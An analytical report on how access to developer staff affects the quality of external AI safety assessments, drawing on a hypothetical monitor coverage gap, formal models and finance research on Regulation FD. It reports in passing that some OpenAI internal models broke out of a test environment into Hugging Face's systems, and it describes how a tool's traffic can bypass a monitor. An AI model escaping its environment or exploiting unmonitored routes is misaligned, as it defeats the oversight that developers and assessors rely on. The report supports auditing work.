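# Access to Developer Staff for External AI Auditors and Its Effect on Assessment Quality

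## What is staff access, and what makes an assessment good?

Staff access means that an outside organisation can put questions to employees of the company it is assessing. In artificial intelligence (AI), these companies are developers, the firms that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. External assessors examine whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether its safeguards work and whether the developer keeps to its own safety rules. Besides testing models and reading documents, they increasingly ask to talk to the people who build the models and run the safeguards. As of late 2026, nobody has measured whether these conversations make AI assessments more accurate. The nearest measurements come from finance, where researchers have studied stock analysts who talk privately with company managers.

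METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing advanced models, do much of today's external assessment. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) considered evaluation organisations like these, along with accounting firms, consultancies, security auditors and law firms, for checking whether a developer follows its own rules. They judged that the evaluation organisations know the technology best but had never done such a review, while law firms are practised interviewers but probably lack the technical knowledge.

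*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a model, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is an assessment that follows a systematic procedure and gives other people assurance about its findings. Some assessments start from work the developer has already done. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says one function of outside assessors is to check how a developer's staff tested a model and whether their conclusions are well supported.

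### Models, documents and people

An assessor can examine models, documents and people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence similarly, but groups models with the live systems that run and monitor them under "infrastructure". Most outside evaluations so far have examined only the model, which assessors query remotely before its release. Some have gone further. For a report on the risks of AI agents inside four large developers, METR used the companies' most capable internal models and unpublished information about how staff use them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

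A test shows what a model does under test conditions, and documents record what the developer has decided, measured or promised. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as why a rule has an exception.

In a hypothetical case, a developer lets its employees use a new model for programming and research before release. Because the model can act by itself on the company's computers, a second program, the monitor, reads a record of its actions and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. The developer gives an external assessor a document containing the sentence "Our monitoring covers all internal use of the model." One of its engineers knows this is false, because she runs large batches of experiments with a tool that reaches the model by a route the monitor does not cover. The monitoring team granted the exemption months ago to save computing costs, and nobody updated the document.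 The tool accounts for 8 per cent of internal use.

Nobody in this story has lied, and testing the model would not reveal the exemption. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains why documents are not enough either. Policies and system descriptions let an auditor judge the design of a control. To learn whether the control works, the auditor also needs interviews, walkthroughs in which staff show how a process runs, and records of past incidents. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where written procedures existed but audits of the actual work found that people systematically failed to follow them.

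The monitoring case is also plausible. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic went unmonitored. In July 2026 some of its internal models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. A developer can therefore report high coverage for one category of activity while leaving much of another unmonitored.

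### Degrees of staff access

Access to staff comes in degrees. What mostly changes from one to the next is who decides whom the assessor hears, and about what.

The most limited form of staff access is a written answer. The simplest written answer is an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that a given fact is true. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts yes/no attestations about internal tests at the minimal end of its scale of access. The scale has no separate category for talking to staff. A questionnaire lets the developer say more, and the one METR sent to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its 2026 report brought out information that was not in their public documents.

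In the invented case, an attestation would have repeated the mistake, because someone on the policy team would have looked up the document and signed in good faith. A questionnaire would do better only if answering it required a fresh check. Staff would answer yes to "Do you monitor all internal use?", but they might go and ask the engineer if the questionnaire said "List every tool that can call the model, and state for each whether the monitor reads its traffic."

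An interview allows follow-up questions. If the developer picks the interviewees, the assessor will probably meet the head of the monitoring team, who explains the system often and tends to describe it as designed. A direct question about exceptions may remind her of the exemption. But she may not know about it if her predecessor granted it before she took the job. The assessor would then understand much better how the monitor works but still overestimate how much it covers.

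An assessor who chooses whom to interview can reach people who only use the model, including the engineer. To choose, the assessor needs an organisation chart or a staff list. If one employee in twenty knows about the exemption, ten interviews with people drawn at random will include at least one who knows about 40 per cent of the time, and thirty interviews will do so almost 80 per cent of the time. The chance of learning about the exemption is lower if some of those who know don't speak. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why employees hold back from reviewers, including fear of retaliation and worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement.

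Informal contact can help assessors learn things they did not know to ask about. In his 2026 essay *send them in*, the policy writer Anton Leicht imagines a few assessors who are permanently present at a developer, reading its internal chat, sitting in the cafeteria and asking executives for conversations. The engineer might mention to them over lunch that the batch tool is cheap to run because the monitor does not cover it. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to disclose more in such conversations than through formal channels, perhaps including worries they have not raised with management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive talk to places the assessor cannot see. The engineer's remark would only be a lead, since the engineer could be out of date and an overheard remark is awkward to publish.

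Employee-level access lets the assessor follow up the lead. It means access to people, tools and documents close to that of an employee who does similar work, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised it to outside evaluators in 2026. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer for weeks or months, can open the monitor's settings, send a harmless request through the batch tool and look for it in the monitor's log. The evaluator can then count the tool's traffic to get the 8 per cent. The contribution of conversation is hard to isolate here, because the evaluator got the idea from the engineer but used the log to prove it. Employee-level access also doesn't guarantee much by itself, since most employees in the example have never heard of the exemption.

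The order is one of control, and it does not rank results. A sharp questionnaire can beat a dull month in the cafeteria.

### The parts of assessment quality

METR says its highest priority is that its assessments of companies be "accurate and impartial". A good assessment is also complete, calibrated and checkable.

Accuracy is how close a judgement is to the facts. In the example, the monitor covers 92 per cent of internal use, so an assessor who trusts the document and reports full coverage is 8 percentage points too high. The direction of an error matters as much as its size, but the literature labels it inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues use "false positive" for a company that passes a review it should have failed. Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on dangerous capabilities, use it for an exaggerated danger, and call a danger that evaluators miss a "false negative". "False reassurance"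 and "false alarm" are clearer terms. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their systems so often.

Bias is error that is consistently in one direction and does not shrink as more evidence of the same kind comes in. Ten assessors who all read the same document will all report 100 per cent, and averaging their answers does not reduce the error. If each had instead drawn a hundred sessions at random from all internal use and checked whether the monitor recorded them, their answers would mostly have fallen between 87 and 97 per cent, and the average would have been close to the true figure of 92. Each sampler's answer is less precise than the document readers' answers appear to be, but averaging more samples brings the estimate closer to the truth.

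An assessment is incomplete if it leaves out something that matters, even if every sentence in it is correct. For example, an assessor might test the monitor on a hundred disguised misdeeds and correctly report that it catches ninety, without mentioning the tool that the monitor doesn't cover.

An assessor is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the statements she makes with 90 per cent confidence are true. She can know very little and still be well calibrated. If her only evidence is a document from the developer, "The developer told us that its monitoring covers all internal use; we did not verify this" is much better than "we are confident that monitoring is complete", because it doesn't express more confidence than the document supports.

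Checkability is how far other people can retrace the assessor's steps. It depends on what the assessor publishes about methods and evidence, and on redaction, the removal of material at the developer's request. Charnock and colleagues observe that outsiders who see only a summary report cannot weigh the evidence behind its conclusions. Even a detailed report can have gaps that readers cannot locate. For example, METR acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that some supporting context was missing, but did not mark each gap.

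An assessment can gain one of these qualities while losing another, and staff access is one thing that can cause this. Suppose the assessor has confirmed the exemption and wants to publish. The engineer does not want anyone to recognise her, and the developer reasonably asks the assessor to leave out the tool's name and route, since an intruder could use them. The assessor can then publish only a sentence such as "monitoring covers most, but not all, internal use". The assessor now knows more than the people who wrote the developer's document did, and this sentence is more accurate than theirs. But readers cannot check it, and someone who distrusts the assessor has little reason to accept it. If the developer had published its document and the assessor had merely copied the figure from it, the assessor would have been wrong, but anyone could have traced the error.

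Interviews can also make an assessor more confident than the evidence warrants. After twenty friendly, well-informed interviews about the monitor, an assessor may feel quite sure of a coverage figure that none of the interviewees had any reason to look up. A simple formal model can make precise how conversations add information and bias at the same time.

### Judgements that nobody can score

Measuring accuracy, bias or calibration requires finding out what was true. In finance, an analyst forecasts a company's earnings, the company routinely publishes its results some months later, and the difference is the error. With many analysts and companies, a researcher can work out whose errors are smaller, whether forecasts tend to be too high, and whether analysts who meet managers do better than those who do not.

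An assessor can settle the narrow claim in the monitoring example in an afternoon by sending a request through the tool. Readers of an assessment usually want to know something wider, which is whether the monitoring would catch a model doing something dangerous before serious harm followed. We may never find out, even in hindsight. If a year passes without incident, the monitoring may have worked, or the model may have tried nothing. If something does go wrong, an assessor who put the chance at 2 per cent could still have been right. Checking such estimates would take a long run of similar judgements, which is hard to get because there are only a few frontier developers and their systems keep changing.

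An assessment can also change what it describes. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together, with the chance to fix faults before publication. If the developer connects the batch tool to the monitor the week after that lunch, the assessment will have served its purpose, even though its finding that "coverage is incomplete" will be false by the time anyone reads it.

The phrase "all internal use" is also ambiguous. Homewood and colleagues warn that many safety commitments are worded so loosely that compliance is a matter of interpretation. If the developer decides that automated batches of experiments do not count as use, its document was correct all along, and the engineer's remark revealed only a disagreement about what "use" means.

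Incidents occasionally show whether an assessment was right, as the break-in at Hugging Face did for OpenAI's monitoring, but they reveal only the faults that caused noticeable trouble. Measuring how private conversations affect professional judgement therefore has to start with occupations where people later learn whether the judgements were correct.

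## How can talking to staff improve or worsen a judgement?

Staff can fill gaps in an assessor's knowledge, but they can also mislead her without lying, often in the same conversation. Whether access improves her judgement depends on how much she learns compared with how biased the answers are.

### What staff can add

Staff can reveal unrecorded details, like the batch tool's exemption in the monitoring example, and also whole systems that the assessor did not know about. Developers run many models besides the ones they sell, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

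Staff can also explain how a developer arrived at a figure. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor catches 90 per cent of disguised misdeeds. That figure is much weaker evidence if the engineers who tuned the monitor also devised the misdeeds used to test it, and whoever ran the test will know whether they did. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues say that to spot subtle errors in a company's documents, an auditor needs to know how the company produces them and what incentives the writers had.

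Talking to staff can correct an assessor's own misunderstandings. She might see a column headed "reviewed" in the monitor's log and assume that a person looked at each session, when a second program did. An engineer can explain this in a sentence. Otherwise the mistake will affect every calculation that uses the column.

Staff can also tell an assessor which records exist. She cannot request the results of a cancelled test if she has never heard of it. Learning about such records may be the most valuable benefit of talking to staff, because other people can check a record later, unlike a conversation.

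Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that differ partly in how much auditors talk to staff. At the lowest level, auditors interview a few key people about who reports to whom, take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between documents and practice. At the next level, they interview staff across safety, security, policy and product teams, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to catch such gaps in the areas they examine. But these auditors also get logs, decision records and months of extra time, so the scale does not show how much the interviews alone contribute.

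### How answers mislead

Staff can give a slanted account without saying anything false. An employee can choose an incident that ended well as her example, or give a range but dwell on its better end. A developer that picks the interviewees can add its own bias. Staff may also make the developer look worse. A safety engineer who wants a bigger budget, for example, has a reason to exaggerate the gaps.

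Colleagues also share blind spots, for example when everyone on the monitoring team takes the coverage figure from a dashboard that omits the batch tool.

After several weeks with a team, an assessor may grow sympathetic and read an ambiguous log entry in the team's favour, or soften a sentence that would embarrass someone she likes. This argument rests on ordinary experience, and nobody has measured the effect in AI assessments. Incentives could also bias assessors in the developer's favour, since evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, as Brundage and colleagues note. The finance researcher Terence Lim has modelled a similar exchange, in which stock analysts accept some bias to keep a useful source.

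### One conversation in numbers

A small model shows how these gains and harms combine. Suppose the assessor wants to know what percentage of internal use the monitor covers. She has checked about 180 randomly chosen sessions, which gives her an estimate with a typical error of 2 percentage points. The variance of that error, the average of its square, is V = 4. She then asks a member of staff, whose answer equals the truth plus random noise with variance s² and a constant bias b that the assessor does not know about.

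She combines the two figures, giving the staff answer a weight w and her own estimate the rest. If there were no lean, the weight that minimises her expected squared error would be

w = V/(V + s²).

She relies more on staff when her own evidence is poor (large V) and less when their answers are noisy (large s²). The error of her combined estimate is then (1 − w) times her own error, plus w times the noise, plus w times b. Her own error and the noise are independent and average zero, so the expected square is

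(1 − w)²V + w²s² + w²b² = Vs²/(V + s²) + w²b².

Without the conversation it would have been V. The information in the answer therefore reduces the error by V − Vs²/(V + s²), which simplifies to V²/(V + s²). The lean adds w²b², or V²b²/(V + s²)². Comparing the two, the conversation helps only if

b² < V + s².

With V = 4 and s² = 1, the weight is 0.8, and a lean of more than about 2.2 points gives the assessor a larger expected squared error than if she had asked nobody. The table gives this error for three sizes of lean.

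| Lean of staff answers (b) | Without staff | With staff | What the assessor believes | With staff, if she allows for a lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.12 |
| 2 points | 4 | 3.36 | 0.8 | 2.45 |
| 3 points | 4 | 6.56 | 0.8 | 2.86 |

The assessor believes her squared error is 0.8 in every row, because she calculates it without b. Her calibration therefore suffers even where her accuracy improves. At a lean of 2 points, the conversation has made her slightly more accurate, but her real squared error is four times what she thinks. At 3 points, if the errors follow a normal distribution, her 95 per cent confidence range will contain the true value less than a quarter of the time.

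Comparing the staff figure with her own would not reliably reveal a lean. V + s² is also the variance of the gap between two honest, unbiased figures, so a lean just large enough to do harm is no larger than an ordinary disagreement. Even at 3 points, a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level would flag the difference only about 27 per cent of the time.

The break-even condition also implies that biased staff are more useful to an assessor who knows little. An assessor who had checked about 740 sessions would have a typical error of 1 point on her own, so V would be 1. A lean of 2 points, which left the first assessor slightly better off, would raise this assessor's expected squared error from 1 to 1.5. Testimony can help her less because her own evidence is better, so she should trust it less.

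A fluent expert who gives exact figures can do more damage than a vague one with the same lean, because the assessor has more reason to believe her. If staff answers were noisier, with s² = 4, the assessor would give them a weight of 0.5, and a lean of 3 points would produce an error of 4.25 instead of 6.56.

The harm arises because the assessor doesn't recognise the lean. If she knew b, she could subtract it. If she only suspects that answers lean by something like 3 points, in a direction she cannot predict, she can treat the lean as extra noise with variance 9. The weight then drops from 0.8 to about 0.29, which gives the last column of the table. She loses much of the benefit when staff are unbiased, but avoids the loss when they are biased. How suspicious she should be is a practical judgement that depends on whether the lean is usually small, which can't be determined from the model.

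### When many interviews count as few

Asking more people is an obvious remedy, but it removes only the errors that they do not share. Suppose n people answer the same question, each with noise variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. We can split each person's error into a common part with variance rs² and a personal part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging shrinks the personal part and leaves the common part alone, so the variance of the average is

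rs² + (1 − r)s²/n = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

For independent answers the variance would be s² divided by their number. The n correlated answers are therefore worth

n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. Fifteen answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 15/8, or about 1.9. A hundred would be worth 1.98, and no number could be worth more than 1/r, which here is 2. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who studied what a decision maker gains from several experts whose errors are related.

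No one has published r, the correlation between people's errors, for the staff of an AI developer. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts' judgements in other fields. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine received the same five pieces of information and forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations in other studies ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures probably overstate the correlation between errors, because forecasts also agree when everybody is right. If the errors at *Time* were as correlated as the forecasts, the 13 forecasts together would have been about as informative as 1.6 independent ones.

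Broomell and Budescu list the same data, similar training and open discussion of one another's views as causes of agreement between experts, and all three are common inside a company. In their mathematical model, each expert forms an opinion as a weighted average of the available clues, with some random error. Experts agree more when the clues are correlated and when they give similar weights to the same clues. An assessor can do little about the clues that a team shares, but she can talk to people who see different ones. Three people with unrelated errors are more informative than the fifteen colleagues in the example. Broomell and Budescu also cite earlier work by Robin Hogarth showing that a new expert who lowers the average correlation can add more than one with a better individual record. After three interviews with the monitoring team, an assessor may therefore learn more from a moderately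 informed user of the batch tool than from the team's best engineer.

Extra interviews can do harm. With V = 4 and s² = 1 as before, and every answer leaning by 2 points, one interview reduces the expected squared error from 4 to 3.36. If the assessor instead averages fifteen answers and treats them as independent, she thinks the average is extremely precise and gives it a weight of 0.98, so she absorbs nearly the whole lean. She believes her expected squared error is less than 0.1, but it is about 3.9 if the noise is independent. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, the error is about 4.4, which is worse than the 4 she would have had without talking to anyone.

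### What to make of silence

The model so far covers only the answers staff give. Developers can also say nothing, and economists have a theory of what a listener should conclude from silence.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or make a vague claim, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, a seller who expects this does best to reveal the number, and buyers learn how many apples the box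 holds.

The argument applies only to statements that someone can easily check afterwards. Grossman writes that a doctor can name her medical school, but that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. Much of what staff say in interviews is closer to the ulcer doctor's claim. For example, an assessor can't test "our monitoring is very strong" the way they could test "the monitor reads every session from these six tools."

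In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and may conceal but not misstate them. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer allows for this by assuming the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An interview also limits how many facts an assessor can take in. If she hears about five good test results in an hour and knows the developer ran twenty tests, she should assume the other fifteen results are no better than the worst of the five. She cannot make this adjustment if she doesn't know how many tests there were.

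Milgrom recognised the difficulty. His main result assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore what happens when the buyer cannot. Dye (1985) addressed that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which asks why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. In one of his two explanations, outsiders cannot tell whether the manager has the information. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one who has no news, and honest managers without news cannot prove they have none.

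The same could happen with an internal test of a developer's safeguards. Let the score lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let q be the chance that nobody ran the test. The developer wants the assessor to think well of the safeguards, so it discloses any score above the estimate she would form if it stayed silent. Call that estimate t. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general equation for such thresholds. If disclosure costs nothing, it becomes

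q(½ − t) = (1 − q)t²/2.

The left side is how much untested safeguards, which score ½ on average, raise her estimate, and the right side is how much hidden bad scores lower it. Solving for t gives √q/(1 + √q).

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the test was run, t is 0.41. A developer with a score of 0.3 stays silent, and the assessor credits it with 0.41. Her estimate is right on average across all silent developers, but too high for those that are hiding a score. If q, the chance that nobody ran the test, falls to 10 per cent, t falls to 0.24, and the same developer does better to reveal its 0.3. As q approaches zero, so does t, and the outcome approaches Grossman's full disclosure.

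Staff access can reduce q. If an engineer mentions that the team ran the test in March, the assessor still doesn't know the score, but the developer can no longer appear never to have run the test. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1998), Dye analysed investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the more bad news the firm discloses. This gives assessors a reason to ask several people which tests the developer has run, including those it abandoned, before asking about any results.

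Access that occasionally reveals the results themselves may discourage developers from volunteering information. *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure* (Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, 2022) adds leaks to Dye's model. Leaks showing only that information exists put pressure on managers to disclose. But if leaks of the information itself are rare, making them somewhat more likely can reduce voluntary disclosure. When nothing leaks, investors are more willing to believe that there was nothing to hide, so managers gain more by staying silent.

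This effect may be small compared with what the assessor learns from the leaks. In the example where q is one half, suppose staff disclose a withheld score one time in five. The threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.43, so the developer volunteers a little less, but the share of completed tests whose scores stay hidden falls from 41 to 34 per cent. The assessor is better off overall, provided she does not take a few uneventful interviews as proof that no bad result exists.

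Ebert and colleagues also find that leaks put less pressure on managers who can disclose late and care mainly about the long-run share price. A developer in a similar position could wait to see whether the assessor hears of a test, and hand over the result only if she does. If she kept a record of which results arrived only after she asked, it would give her reason to trust the developer's silence on other subjects less.

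A company may stay silent for innocent reasons other than ignorance. Disclosure may help a competitor or, in the case of safeguards, an intruder. Bertomeu and colleagues model costs of this kind, which the company knows and outsiders can only guess at. They fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found strong support for such costs. The forecasts also included a good deal of bad news, which the standard models would rule out, so companies evidently do not simply hide whatever looks bad. An assessor who treats every refusal as an admission will therefore raise false alarms. Staff can sometimes help her recognise innocent refusals, since an engineer may be free to confirm that a test exists and explain why its result is sensitive without giving the score.

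## What happened to analysts' forecasts when private access was cut?

Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms, where they forecast companies' earnings and publish advice on whether to buy or sell the shares. To make a forecast, an analyst reads the company's accounts, builds a financial model and talks to people who know the business, including its managers. Twice since 2000, an outside event has suddenly restricted those conversations. In October 2000, a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) barred managers from privately giving important information to chosen analysts. In spring 2020, the COVID-19 lockdowns stopped analysts from meeting almost anyone in person. Researchers have treated both events as natural experiments, comparing forecasts from before and after to see how much the lost access had mattered.

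In a 2001 survey by the Association for Investment Management and Research, a professional body, about 90 per cent of sell-side analysts said they had regularly interviewed top managers individually before Regulation FD, and 80 per cent said they had regularly received guidance on earnings. About 70 per cent reported less contact after the rule. Agrawal and Chadha (2002), in *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?*, cite these figures as a sign that access fell. However, the association had opposed the rule, and its respondents had a reason to complain. Their forecasts are better evidence of whether their work suffered.

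### Absolute and relative error

Most of the studies measure a forecast error as

error = |actual earnings per share − forecast| / share price.

If an analyst forecasts earnings of $1.00 a share, the company reports $0.94 and the share costs $50, the error is 0.06/50, or 0.0012. Dividing by the price makes large and small companies comparable. Dividing by earnings would give absurd results for companies that earn almost nothing or make a loss. The vertical bars remove the sign of the error, so the formula measures accuracy but not bias. An analyst who is always 6 cents too high scores the same as one who is 6 cents too high half the time and 6 cents too low the rest.

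An analyst's absolute error is how far her forecast is from the company's actual earnings. A relative error compares her with others who forecast the same company's earnings for the same quarter, usually by subtracting their average error. Suppose three analysts miss by 4, 6 and 8 cents. Their relative errors are −2, 0 and +2. If they all lose a useful source and miss by 10, 12 and 14 cents the next year, their relative errors do not change. Relative errors calculated this way add up to zero for each company and quarter, so they cannot show whether forecasts got worse overall. An analyst's relative error can even improve while her forecasts get worse. If two analysts go from errors of 4 and 8 cents to errors of 10 and 11, the weaker one's relative error falls from +2 to +0.5, although her forecast is 3 cents further from the actual earnings.

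Relative errors are still useful because they remove shocks that hit all of a company's analysts together. If a factory burns down, every forecast for that company will be too high, and subtracting the analysts' average error takes out most of the effect. However, relative errors only show whether analysts who had more access lost more accuracy than the others. Absolute errors can show whether forecasts got worse after a loss of access, but a recession in the same year will distort them.

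### What Regulation FD banned

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, approved the rule in August 2000, and it took effect on 23 October. It covers material information, roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A company that deliberately gives such information to an analyst or a large investor must publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses it by accident, the company has 24 hours to publish it. Under the rule, a finance director could no longer tell one analyst that her forecast looked a few cents too high without also telling the public.

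Private meetings remained legal, and managers could still share details that are not material by themselves but help an analyst complete a "mosaic". *Regulation FD* (Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, 2013), a review of the research, reports signs that they did. The rule is also hard to enforce, because private meetings typically leave no record and managers can convey information through tone and gesture (Durney, Fisch and Kyung, 2020). In 2005 the SEC lost its first court case under the rule, against the software company Siebel Systems. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts' reports became more informative afterwards, especially around private meetings.

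Even so, the rule seems to have changed how information reached investors. Share prices had long made about as many company-specific moves on days without public news as on days with it, which suggests that some investors were hearing things early. According to *Is news really news?*, this pattern disappeared after the US introduced Regulation FD and the European Union adopted similar rules. The studies of Regulation FD therefore measure a real loss, but only of one kind of access. Analysts could no longer count on private earnings guidance, but other conversations continued.

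### Larger errors in a bad year

Agrawal and Chadha compared forecasts for the first three quarters under the rule with forecasts for the same quarters in earlier years. For each quarter, they looked at two forecasting periods of about two months each. The average error of individual analysts rose in all six comparisons. In the five where the rise was statistically significant, it ranged from 44 to 119 per cent.

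They then compared each analyst's forecasts for a company only with the same analyst's earlier forecasts for that company, so changes in who followed which company could not explain the result. Errors still rose by 0.6% of the share price, or 30 cents on a $50 share, for forecasts made early in the cycle, and by less for later ones. The increase was much larger for companies worth $200 million or less than for bigger ones. This may be because private guidance mattered most where public information was scarce, but small companies' earnings may also be harder to predict in a downturn.

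The published version, *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006), extended the data to almost ten years and again found larger errors, mainly in early forecasts and for smaller companies. Analysts also disagreed more with one another, and the disagreement grew over time.

The rule's effect is hard to isolate because it was introduced as the internet boom was collapsing. The US economy entered a recession in March 2001, and earnings are harder to forecast when business conditions change. Agrawal and Chadha tried to separate the rule's effect from the economy's in several ways. They noted that average errors had already risen for the last quarter of 2000, before the recession began. When they adjusted for companies that made losses or whose earnings had fallen by half or more, the increase shrank only a little. They also compared industries and found that errors rose in finance,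 technology, basic industries and consumer non-durables in that quarter, although only consumer services saw profits fall by 10 per cent or more.

These checks make it unlikely that falling profits explain everything, but they don't rule out the downturn as a cause, because an industry can earn more than it did a year earlier and still fall far short of what analysts expected. Agrawal and Chadha also split forecasts for the last quarter of 2000 into those made before 23 October and those made later. Errors were already unusually large in the earlier group, when private guidance was still legal. Companies may have stopped giving guidance as soon as the SEC approved the rule, or the economy may already have been making earnings harder to predict.

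The longer data make the recession less of a concern, because they run well past it. A 2005 version of the paper covers March 1995 to June 2004, according to CXO Advisory, an investment research site. But the longer period also includes other changes, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US accounting rules, and a 2003 settlement that forced large banks to separate research from investment banking.

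Partha Mohanram and Shyam Sunder reached a different conclusion. In an early version of their work, published by New York University's Stern School of Business, they matched forecasts from November 1999 to June 2000 with forecasts for the same companies and the same fiscal quarters a year later. The average error rose by 77 per cent, from 0.0022 to 0.0039 of the share price, but the median barely changed, so the increase came largely from a minority of forecasts with large errors. In cents, the average error rose by only 27 per cent, from 4.9 to about 6.2, which suggests that falling share prices inflated the 77 per cent figure. Agrawal and Chadha had anticipated this problem and got similar results when they repeated their analysis with expected sales per share in place of the share price.

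When Mohanram and Sunder adjusted for the size of the earnings surprise, the effect of the rule was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that large, unexpected falls in earnings, rather than the loss of access, may have caused the increase in forecast error.

How convincing this is depends on what counts as a surprise. Earnings can fall from the previous year whether or not managers talk to analysts, so it is reasonable to adjust for such a fall. A shortfall against analysts' expectations is almost the same thing as a forecast error, so adjusting for it would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. Even adjusting for a fall from the previous year can remove some of that effect. If private warnings used to be most valuable just before earnings collapsed, some of the error that seems to come from the collapse actually comes from the lack of warning.

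The results may also depend on which companies are studied. Mohanram and Sunder's later work covered October 1999 to December 2001 and included only companies with at least four forecasts both before and after the rule, according to Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation ‘Fair Disclosure’* (2007), a summary from Sunder's university. The study found no decline in accuracy. But Agrawal and Chadha had found that errors tended to rise more at companies with four or fewer analysts, many of which could not have entered Mohanram and Sunder's sample. Both results could be right if accuracy suffered little at widely followed companies and more at obscure ones. Koch and colleagues' review supports this reading. It found that the average company's information did not seem to suffer, but that small and high-technology companies experienced a "chilling effect", with less information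 reaching the market overall.

### Which analysts lost their edge

Researchers agree more about relative accuracy. *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD on Analysts' Forecast Accuracy* (Findlay and Mathew, 2006) used forecasts by about 3,000 analysts, according to CXO Advisory's *Regulation FD*. Before the rule, analysts at large brokerages and those with long experience of a company tended to be more accurate than their rivals. Findlay and Mathew treated both characteristics as signs of private information, and neither predicted relative accuracy after the rule. Accuracy fell overall, but relative to their peers, analysts who had been better than average got worse and those who had been below average improved.

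The improvement was only relative. In an earlier thesis of the same title, Findlay (2003) divided analysts into superior, average and inferior groups and reported that accuracy declined in all three, but less among the inferior analysts.

Some of this convergence would have happened without the rule. Analysts can top a ranking through luck as well as skill, and luck rarely lasts, so the best performers in one period tend to fall back toward the average in the next. Mohanram and Sunder's early study partly avoids this problem. They ranked analysts by their errors between 1997 and November 1999, then followed the same groups through the year before the rule and the year after it. Most of the effect of luck on the original ranking should have faded by the year before the rule.

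| Analysts' record, 1997–1999 | Average error before the rule | Average error after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 0.0019 | 0.0038 |
| Second quarter | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| Third quarter | 0.0025 | 0.0038 |
| Worst quarter | 0.0030 | 0.0042 |

The best group's advantage over the worst shrank from 0.0011 to 0.0004 of the share price, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Absolute error rose in every group, doubling for the best analysts and increasing by 40 per cent for the worst. The best analysts had also been more likely to work for two kinds of employer with a reputation for good access, large brokerages (44 per cent, against 32 per cent of the worst) and the bank that had taken the company public (4.9 against 2.9 per cent).

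The downturn is a weaker explanation here because it would have to hurt well-connected analysts more than others forecasting in the same market, and there is no obvious reason why it should. It could still have done so if long familiarity with a company is less useful when business conditions suddenly change.

In the later work that Kellogg Insight summarises, large brokerages as a group lost their advantage, but analysts at those firms whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had named "all-stars" in 1999 kept theirs. Mohanram and Sunder attribute this to the all-stars' ability to find new sources. These analysts may also have kept more of the private contact that remained legal.

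### How analysts made up for the loss

In *How has regulation FD affected the operations of financial analysts?* (2006), Mohanram and Sunder argue that analysts put more effort into their own research after losing private access to companies. Sunder gave the example of an analyst who used to learn a retailer's quarterly sales figures from a contact inside the company. Once the contact stops sharing them, the analyst can visit the stores, count customers, estimate what they spend and combine the result with data on national buying trends.

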